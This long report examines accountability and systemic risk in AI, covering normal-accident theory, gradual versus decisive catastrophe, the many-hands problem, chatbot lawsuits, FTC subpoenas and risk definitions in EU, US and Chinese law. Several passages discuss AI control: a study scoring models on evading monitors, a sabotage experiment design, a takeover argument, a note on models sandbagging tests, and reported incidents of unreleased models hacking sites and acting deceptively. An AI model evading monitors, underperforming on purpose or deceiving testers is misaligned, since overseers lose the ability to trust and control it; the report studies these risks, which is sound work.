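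After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded, more bleakly, that some systems will have accidents however hard everyone tries. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarise his theory in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* before criticising it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the systems' parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before operators understand it. In his view, extra safety devices make matters worse by adding complexity. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) holds that systems with catastrophic potential that cannot be divided into separate modules, such as existing nuclear plants, should be abandoned.

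Dulac and colleagues call this overly pessimistic. They agree with Perrow that redundancy, meaning extra devices in case the first ones fail, can itself cause accidents. In 1966 the Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of metal, installed as an additional safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts, which often makes the system less complex. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart. Some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, are useful even if nobody predicted what would cause the accident.

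Perrow also favours modular designs, but the two sides disagree about how often a simpler design can do the same job. Dulac and colleagues say it usually can, though with some loss of function or efficiency. They add that deciding how much risk to accept is a moral and political question as well as a technical one.

A second AI model that watches the coding agent adds redundancy, but it may share the agent's blind spots. Keeping the agent away from the tests used to evaluate its successor loosens a link in the system, as does holding its changes until a person has checked them. Both measures slow the agent down, and the company wanted it largely for its speed. Leveson's side has the better argument about what engineers could do, but Perrow's pessimism may still be a good guide to what companies in a race will choose. Lifeboats are also less reassuring here, because a lasting loss of control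 might leave no safe place to escape to.

Even Perrow found it hard to tell unforeseeable accidents from those that followed ignored warnings. Perrow (2011) used the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan to illustrate "normal accidents", the unpredictable accidents that complex systems produce. A year later the plant's owner admitted that it had disregarded warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow concluded that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident.

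### Gradual collapse or sudden takeover

A catastrophe might also build up across a whole society, with no single system responsible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, usually a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller harms weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

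The illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who distrust their governments refuse to cooperate with them, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

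If Kasirzadeh is right, work on privacy, jobs and manipulation is also work to prevent catastrophe, and assessments that examine one company at a time will miss how harms accumulate across companies. The two routes also call for different institutions, so Kasirzadeh proposes both central oversight of the most advanced development, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings.

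The scenario is a thought experiment with weak points. The blackout leaves billions of people in darkness, so it is already a catastrophe and does not show that a modest trigger would be enough. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did spread disruption around the world within months, but most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the threshold for irreversible collapse lies, so it is hard to say what would prove the hypothesis wrong.

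On the decisive route, a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals defeats whatever safeguards people put around it. Kasirzadeh describes the reasoning as a loop in which computing power helps the system acquire more computing power, and each round leaves people less able to intervene. Nothing limits the system in the way that scarce prey limits the number of predators. If this is correct, clearer authority and more careful code review will at best delay the loss of control.

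Barrett and colleagues accept that such a system may be impossible to control. They suggest that modelling it would still be worthwhile if this showed designers that no control structure could work and that they should not build the system. In their own framework, however, they set aside the question of whether developers should train more capable systems.

The analysis can include that question. The argument for inevitable defeat concerns a system that already has extreme abilities and wide access to the world, and people's decisions give it both. An analyst can treat "train a more capable model" and "connect it to the company's infrastructure" as control actions, and ask who could refuse them and on what evidence. Someone who finds the argument convincing should put nearly all their effort into those early decisions.

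### Evidence that would separate these views

Records could settle part of the disagreement about organisations. A developer could plant harmless but faulty changes in its review process, as the hospital did with invented conversations, and see whether reviewers catch fewer over time. Near misses could help to distinguish Perrow's view from the argument about ignored warnings, provided that investigators also count the warnings after which nothing happened. Kasirzadeh's case for the accumulative hypothesis would become stronger if power supplies, markets and public trust took longer to recover after each comparable AI-related disruption.

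Experiments can test whether the model or its surroundings matters more. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict failures from tests of the model. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful abilities and skill at evading monitoring, and multiplied each model's three scores. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases in contained environments, and counted a failure only when a model completed the harmful task and an AI monitor missed it.

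The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. This is good evidence that models differ in ways that matter and that tests that need relatively few resources can detect the difference. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95. Some of the agreement was also built in, because each scenario combined one item from each of the three scores. Across individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. Every model faced the same monitor, so the study could not show how much a better one would have helped.

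A more informative experiment would vary the models and the safeguards together and instruct the models to attempt sabotage. The figures below are invented and show the share of sabotage attempts that succeed.

| Safeguards | Weaker model | Stronger model, if safeguards still work | Stronger model, if ability overwhelms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Strict | 4% | 6% | 55% |

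Against the weaker model, strict safeguards stop nine-tenths of the sabotage that would otherwise succeed. If they do the same against stronger models, much of the investment should go to the surrounding system. If the two rows converge as models improve, people who expect a capable system to defeat any structure have the stronger argument, and developers should stop relying on the safeguards before they fail completely.

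If strict safeguards failed against a current model, the developer would have good reason to withdraw that model's access immediately. If they held, the result would apply only to models up to that level of ability, and only if the model had really tried to get past them, since a model that deliberately underperformed would make the safeguards look better than they were.

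## Assigning responsibility when many parties contribute

When a test shows that a developer's safeguards no longer work, somebody has to withdraw the model's access that day. The published frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues studied did not specify who should do this. Their study covered a single company, but in most uses of AI several organisations each control part of the system. Critics suspect that blaming the whole system will leave nobody accountable.

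### The problem of many hands

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Its software contained errors. The manufacturer had removed hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models, and at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Operators had grown used to the machine's frequent, cryptic error messages. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the case, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used it in a 1996 essay on how computers weaken accountability.

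When many people contribute to an accident, the person closest to the harm is often not the one who made the decisive choice. Nissenbaum called this difficulty "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), an update that Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes four levels at which it occurs. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program, separate teams write its parts, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault.

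Machine learning adds more contributors. One group may choose the data, another the type of model, and a third the test used to pick the best version. Many companies also start from a model trained by someone else, which was itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through this chain as a solvable technical problem.

Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. People excuse errors as bugs that nobody can prevent, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Machine learning makes the first excuse more plausible. If a skin-cancer detector achieves the 94% accuracy its developer promised, the developer can describe every missed tumour as an expected error, even though people decided that 94% was good enough.

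A dispute over Amazon's facial-recognition service, Rekognition, shows how two parties can each hold the other responsible. According to *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare photos of members of Congress with arrest photos. It reported false matches, 40% of them for people of colour, and concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon's researchers replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold, which was lower than Amazon recommended for such a task. Amazon had left customers free to ignore its recommendation, so nobody enforced the higher threshold.

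System-level analysis could make such disputes worse, because listing every contributor gives each one others to blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find the point of failure or the party able to fix it. If 20 organisations contributed to an injury, each may feel only one-twentieth responsible, even though the victim suffers all of the harm.

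Calling a problem systemic can also become a reason to wait. If the whole system is the cause, only changing the whole system seems adequate, and that may require new laws or an agreement among competitors. Every company can sincerely support such a change without altering its own product. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails, including responsibility that exists only in name and the belief that AI is inevitable or too complex to govern.

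### Looking too far from the accident

Safety researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s. The British psychologist James Reason had done much to persuade investigators to look beyond pilots and operators to managers and designers. He is best known for the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. But in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) he warned that the shift away from operators might have gone too far, and that investigators were looking for causes too distant in time and place from the event.

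Reason objected that remote conditions explain little about a particular accident, since organisations that have no accidents share them, and that the system's managers usually cannot change them. Transport-safety researchers including Steven Shorrock and Mark Young later raised similar doubts about how investigators applied Reason's model. Reason and these researchers were judging from experience rather than measurements, but they accepted that organisations cause accidents.

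Commercial pressure on AI developers is an example of a remote condition. An analyst who traces a failure back to it and stops there learns very little. Every large developer is under this pressure, so it cannot explain why one company's chatbot failed on a particular night, and the engineer who has to prevent the next failure cannot remove it.

The warning suggests a stopping rule, which system-level analysis otherwise lacks. The analyst keeps moving outwards as long as they can name someone who could have changed the condition and say how the outcome would then have differed. This may exclude commercial pressure from a company's own review, but commercial pressure belongs in the analysis of a regulator that can act on it by imposing the same testing period on every developer.

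### What AI developers say about their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but nearly always saw dealing with it as a job for someone outside their team.

Their reasons for not taking full responsibility depended on their place in the chain. People who made general tools said they could not know what others would do with them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. An engineer who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. Closer to the users, a technical lead at a virtual-reality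 company with defence clients was glad that programme managers in another department dealt with the customers.

Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity is a sensible way to write code, but the interviewees also applied it to their obligations. Their employers encouraged this. One man had no time in his week for questions of responsible AI, and another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's contracts on ethical grounds.

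The same people could behave differently when they saw who would be affected. A client asked one team for software to track the movements of garment workers. An engineer who watched the client's videos realised that the workers were there from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. and that the software would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

The study is good evidence of how engineers understand their jobs, but it cannot show how often harm follows. The researchers found some of their interviewees through existing contacts and referrals, and the study predates ChatGPT. An older interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that developers left the main responsibility to users even when they were committed to preventing harm.

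Users of AI are often badly placed to accept responsibility for its risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers may keep what they know about a risk confidential, or may not realise they have created one. Some risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. The paper proposes that the organisation using the AI remain the main responsible party, but that its suppliers have duties based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

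### Explaining, blaming and holding to a duty

Much of the argument about diffused responsibility comes from confusing three different activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes one common form of this confusion, equating responsibility with legal liability.

An explanation of how an accident happened should include everything that made a difference. Leveson tells investigators that blame is the enemy of safety, partly because people who fear punishment hide what they know.

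Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, say that a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty conduct caused it. James Reason recommended a substitution test, which is to consider whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little.

An organisation can be held responsible for breaching a duty if the duty was set beforehand and there is evidence of the breach, even without a full explanation of what happened or a guilty individual. After fake phone calls imitated President Biden's voice in 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million. Lingo had not made the recording, but it had transmitted the calls and had duties as a carrier. The commission separately fined the political consultant behind the calls.

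Explanation, blame and duty lead to different conclusions in the case of the hospital chatbot. The developer's new model version, the hospital's review queue and the shortage of staff all help explain a missed heart attack. No clinician deserves blame for leaving a rating unchanged in a conversation that the queue never displayed. The hospital still failed in a duty, because its policy promised that clinicians would review the chatbot's suggestions.

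The best reply to the charge that system-level analysis excuses people is that a control structure identifies who could have enforced each constraint. An honestly drawn one replaces "the system failed" with a list of organisations and what each did not do. Widening the boundary of the analysis then adds accountable parties. They need not split responsibility between them. If either of two companies could have prevented an injury, both can be fully responsible for it.

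A control structure shows which parties could have acted, but deciding which of them should have acted is a moral or legal judgement. When a developer and an app maker can both enforce the same constraint, someone has to decide in advance which of them is responsible for it.

### Naming an owner for every constraint

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, an app maker uses it to build a homework tutor, and a school gives the tutor to 900 pupils. Late one night a 14-year-old writes that she wants to hurt herself. The tutor answers kindly, suggests that she talk to someone, and offers to continue with the algebra. No adult reads the conversation until three weeks later, when she is in hospital.

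Each organisation has a document that leaves some responsibility for safety to another organisation. The developer's usage policy requires customers to add safeguards for children. The app maker's contract makes the school responsible for supervising its pupils, and the school's policy relies on the app maker's safety features.

To prevent this, the organisations should name one owner for each constraint before the tutor goes into use. They should also record the power the owner needs, the information the owner will receive and what happens if the constraint fails. Three entries might look like this.

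| Constraint | Owner | Power needed | Information received | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor flags messages about self-harm | App maker's head of safety | To change the filter and reject a new model version | Weekly results from 200 invented messages | The app maker switches the tutor off until it passes |
| A trained adult responds to every flag within 30 minutes | School's safeguarding lead | To set the hours when pupils can use the tutor | A log of flags and response times | The school closes the tutor at times it cannot staff |
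| The developer gives 30 days' notice before changing the model | Developer's head of customer safety | To delay the change for apps that children use | Confirmation that each app maker has tested the new version | The app maker keeps the old version and recovers its costs |

The app maker is responsible for the first constraint because it knows the users are children and can test the finished product. The developer should also train its model to respond well to such messages, but it doesn't know which of its thousands of customers serve schools. If the two companies shared responsibility for the constraint, each could reasonably expect the other to run the weekly test.

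The second entry is the most likely to be false. Suppose the filter flags 40 messages a week, most of them false alarms, and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the safeguarding lead has three hours. If 24 of the flags come outside school hours, closing the tutor at those times would leave 16, which take 2 hours and 40 minutes. But only the purchasing office, which manages the contract, can change the tutor's hours. Until the school gives the safeguarding lead that power, she is the owner in name only, and the obvious person to blame after an accident. Researchers call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

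Closing the tutor at night may also lead a pupil in distress to turn to another chatbot that alerts nobody. The app maker could instead employ a night team for all the schools it serves, which would make it responsible for the constraint at night. The school and the app maker may disagree about who should pay, but it is better to have that argument before the launch.

The manager responsible for releasing the new model on time should not own the third constraint, because a person who loses a bonus by delaying a release is a poor choice to decide whether to delay it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, cites a proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies.

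Owners also need somebody to answer to. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which one party has to explain itself to a "forum" that can question, judge and perhaps punish it. The school's governors could act as the forum for the safeguarding lead, and the school could do so for the app maker. Neither can make the developer explain itself, because the school has no contract with it. The developer could also refuse the app maker's terms, because the app maker is only one small customer. The law therefore has to impose some duties.

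The procedure also helps with the excuse for waiting. For each constraint, an organisation can ask whether acting alone would reduce the danger. The app maker can test its filter without any change in the law, and should start now. A rule that no homework tutor may serve children without night cover would need a regulator, because if one app maker closed at night alone, its pupils might just move to a competitor. That is a good reason to seek a common rule, but not to skip the weekly test in the meantime.

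### Duties along the value chain

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. One is to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, which is close to the "power needed" column above. Developers of general-purpose models must give information to companies that build on those models.

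These roles can change. The Act treats AI that evaluates what pupils have learned as high-risk. If the school started marking exams with an AI tutor that the app maker had sold only for homework help, the school could legally become the provider because it had changed the system's purpose. The app maker would then have to give the school information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

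This rule keeps the provider's duties from disappearing when a product's use changes, but it may assign them to an organisation that cannot carry them out. Few schools could produce the technical documentation the Act requires of a provider. The rule also gives app makers a reason to prohibit a wide range of uses in their terms. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so a school would need to check which already apply.

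Any scheme for assigning responsibility is harder to apply to open models, because the developer may not know who its users are. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), written for British policymakers, suggests considering how a system is released when deciding who should address its risks. A developer's heaviest duties for an open model should therefore come before release.

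### Lawsuits over chatbot harms

Lawsuits assign responsibility after an injury. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against the company. One of the best known, brought by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, includes claims of wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In a court filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed any cause to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and similar conduct, and noted that its terms barred him from using ChatGPT at his age. The family's lawyer replied that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else" (Carrier Management, 2025).

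OpenAI made a related argument about a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman is suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

Cooper and colleagues would see the appeal to terms of use as an example of ownership without liability, one of their barriers, and they describe companies that make the user the scapegoat. But some of these defences may be sound. A company cannot foresee everything its users will do, and a court has to decide whether the product made a difference. The control-structure question is the narrower one of which constraint OpenAI could have enforced. After the Raine suit, the company announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about signs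 of distress. Such a constraint was therefore feasible, though this doesn't prove that its absence caused the death.

Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Levy (2026), in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, reports that the states accuse the company of harming children and of misleading people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately. They say the harms were foreseeable. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also says no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry instead of one company.

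A common rule would be fairer and probably safer. But the states' claims concern OpenAI's own product, which the company can change without its competitors' agreement. Meta took a similar position after its $18 billion settlement over teenagers and social media in August 2026. It agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Holding Meta to a duty first gave it a motive to support industry-wide change.

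Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms to which many parties contribute. Under strict liability, a victim receives compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, and the party best placed to prevent the harm pays, which gives it a reason to take great care. In the school case, the app maker might pay for a message that the filter missed, and the school for a flag that nobody answered. The main difficulty is that a court would still have to decide who was best placed to prevent the harm, which is easier if the parties have already filled in a table like the one above.

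Liability is much weaker against catastrophe. A company worth $500 billion that caused $2 trillion of damage could pay for a quarter of it at most, and money would not compensate people who had died. Idaho's complaint against OpenAI refers to a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse", but no court could order a remedy after such a collapse. For harm on that scale, someone has to have a duty to prevent it beforehand and the power to stop the work.

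### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

A regulator can examine whether a company met its duties without waiting for a victim to prove an injury. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which were part of an investigation it began in the summer of 2026. The investigation followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing.

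Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Comparing these documents could show whether a company's safeguards matched what it told the public about them. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

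On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but Curi's second *Scoop* (2026) does not identify them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. It had also warned them that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

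Demands for evidence address a practical part of the many-hands problem, though they prove nothing against either company. Victims rarely know which team knew what, but an agency that can compel documents and testimony can find out. The incidents also involve fewer parties than the case of the school's tutor, since a developer testing an unreleased model controls most of the setup around it.

The FTC's legal power is better suited to chatbots that mislead their users than to these incidents. A company whose website was hacked by a model had bought nothing from the developer, and a ban on deception works best where the developer made a promise. If a developer says little about its safeguards, the FTC has less to check. The EU's method has an advantage here because lawmakers set a company's duties regardless of what the company advertises.

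### How diffusion shows in a document

A reader can often tell, before anything goes wrong, that no one has been named as responsible for a decision or task. Widder and Nafus noticed that their interviewees often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently, as when one said that his data "was taken from official available sources". Policies also use the passive voice this way. A parent who reads that "concerning messages will be reviewed and appropriate action taken" does not learn who reads the messages, how soon, or what that person can do.

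Other sentences name too many parties. If a document states that "the school and the app maker share responsibility for pupils' safety," neither party can work out who runs the weekly test. A shared aim is fine if the document then divides the work. The document should also name a backup for each task's owner and state when the backup takes over.

The hardest case to spot is when a person has responsibility without power, because the sentence assigning the responsibility looks complete. For example, "The safeguarding lead is responsible for safe use of the tutor" identifies a person and a clear duty. The reader has to check elsewhere in the document whether she can shut down the tutor, and may find that this always needs approval from a committee that meets once a term.

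The way a risk is worded can also obscure who is responsible for it. Dobbe objects to describing foreseeable malfunctions as causes of "unintended harms". The app maker did not intend its filter to miss a pupil's message, but if its own tests showed that the filter missed one in ten, it launched knowing that some would get through.

Two readers can check in an afternoon whether a policy assigns its duties clearly. Each separately lists the duties, the person who must carry out each one, and the power that person would use. If their answers differ, or either reader leaves a name or power blank, the duty has no reliable owner. They should then phone a few of the people they named, because the safeguarding lead, for example, may have left or may not know about the 30-minute limit.

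## Working with the definitions in standards and law

An organisation that has named an owner for every constraint still has to check which constraints the law or a standard imposes on it. Legal texts and standards define "risk" differently. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000, the general standard on which the international AI standards build, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this definition covers opportunities as well as harms. A biased hiring tool harms applicants, but if it never gets its owner into trouble, it may not affect any of the owner's objectives.

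### Voluntary texts from NIST and ISO

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) comes closest to a system-level analysis. It describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical" and attributes risk to the interaction between technical features and how people use the system, who operates it and the social setting. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping includes stating what a system is for, who has a stake in it and which features of the setting matter.

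In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and the revision was still in progress in August 2026. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. An organisation that relies on that passage should therefore say which version it is citing. Edits to a voluntary framework do not change discrimination law.

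On 29 September 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. A day later, NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* but still listed the framework under its old name. Safety researchers usually use the term for a system far more capable than people, but a recent federal document may use it for a fraud filter.

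The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published three relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how a system may affect individuals, groups and society. An organisation that used only the objectives-based definition of risk could concentrate on its own interests, and the impact assessment described in ISO/IEC 42005 partly corrects this.

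Ziosi and colleagues observe that the first two standards mainly address narrow AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation is expected to work out whether it is a provider, producer or customer of AI, but a company that retrains a general-purpose model for its own staff may be all three.

### The EU's two kinds of risk

The AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research (2025) explains in *AI Act*. The two sets of rules can apply to the same product.

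A system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Act defines "systemic risk" for general-purpose models as a risk specific to their "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

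Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII are mostly properties of the model, such as its size and training data, but they also include how many businesses and other users it has. The Commission adds that the model underlying an agent may qualify because of its autonomy or its use of tools.

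The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, spells out the duties. A developer that signs it agrees to analyse four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It also agrees to look for others. The Code's list of risk sources is wider than the Act's trigger, covering a model's capabilities, its tendencies (including discriminatory bias) and the circumstances of its use, such as the tools it can access, the number of users and the level of human oversight. Signatories must also assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company.

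Signing the Code is voluntary. Following it does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This leaves a gap relevant to loss of control. Lawyers could argue over whether the exemption covers a developer whose staff use an unreleased model to write the company's code.

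### Numerical thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover internal use. It also gives catastrophic risk a number. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

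- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so voluntary standards from NIST and ISO can affect what a developer is legally required to do.

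New York's legislature first passed its equivalent, the RAISE Act, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended it to follow California's definition. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

"Single incident" is the most restrictive phrase in these definitions. If a chatbot's bad advice killed 60 people in a year, one at a time, the total would exceed the threshold but no single incident would.

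### China's framework and its planned legislation

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, distinguishes risks in the technology, risks in its application, and wider risks that follow from its use, such as effects on employment. It also covers loss of control. The framework grades risk by a system's setting, capability and scale of use, so a capable model in a minor role and a simple one used by millions could both deserve attention.

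The framework is guidance, and China's binding rules are in separate texts, including 2023 measures that require providers of generative AI services to take steps against discrimination. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The announcement is a plan and does not yet impose legal duties.

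### The texts side by side

| Text | Unit of analysis | Harms covered | Who must act | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework 1.0 | System in its setting; organisation | Harm to people, organisations, society and the environment | Any organisation that adopts it | No; under revision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Those the organisation identifies, including effects on people | Any organisation that adopts it | Only through a contract or another law |
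| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisation | Anything that affects its objectives | Any organisation that adopts it | No; guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | System | Effects on individuals, groups and society | Any organisation that adopts it | No; guidance |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | System and its purpose | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Provider and deployer | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Model | Large-scale harm specific to the most capable models | Developer | Yes |
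| EU Code of Practice | Model; developer's organisation | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies | Developers that sign | No; one way to show compliance |
| SB 53 | Model; developer's organisation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Mainly large developers | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Model; developer's organisation | As in SB 53 | Mainly large developers | From January 2027 |
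| China's Framework 2.0 | Technology, application and society | Technical failures, misuse, social effects, loss of control | Developers, service providers and users | No; guidance |

Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk-management initiatives for general-purpose AI were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions were turning them into law. Judging by the table, the broadest definitions of harm tend to be in non-binding texts.

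### One assistant in recruitment

Suppose a large developer sells a general-purpose assistant built on a model that exceeds both the European and the Californian computing thresholds. Recruiters at 400 employers, some of them in the EU, paste in applications and ask for the best candidates. In a year the assistant assesses a million applications, 300,000 of them from people over 50, and it rejects these applicants 12 percentage points more often than equally qualified younger ones. That is 36,000 extra rejections, or about 90 per employer, few enough that any one employer could miss the pattern.

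The high-risk rules of the AI Act fit this harm best. They cover AI intended for filtering applications or evaluating candidates (Annex III), and they can reach a company outside the EU that assesses candidates inside it, as the law firm Faegre Drinker notes. But the same recruiter may use the assistant for several tasks. Booking interviews probably falls outside the rules, since McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines are likely to exempt purely logistical tools. The rules do cover ranking applicants. Summarising CVs is harder to place, because a summary that omits a qualification can keep someone from getting an interview.

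The European Commission considers how people behave when judging whether a system can use the EU AI Act's exceptions to the high-risk rules. In one of its examples, a system ranks jobseekers for a public employment agency whose caseworkers may rely on it heavily, and the Commission concludes that the exceptions do not apply. The high-risk rules therefore take more account of the people and organizations around a system than their name suggests.

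These duties are weaker here for two reasons. They do not apply for another year, though existing discrimination and data-protection law already does. They also depend on the system's "intended purpose", which is determined by what the provider writes in its instructions and sales material. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that if the developer never presented its assistant as a recruitment tool, an employer that adapts it for ranking may take on the provider's duties. The employer would then be in a similar position to the school that marked exams with a homework tutor.

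The systemic-risk rules cover only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The 36,000 unfair rejections damage fundamental rights at scale, but a much weaker model could learn the same bias from the same hiring records, so the developer has a good argument that this risk does not qualify. The Code includes discriminatory bias as a source of systemic risk but not as one of its four named risks.

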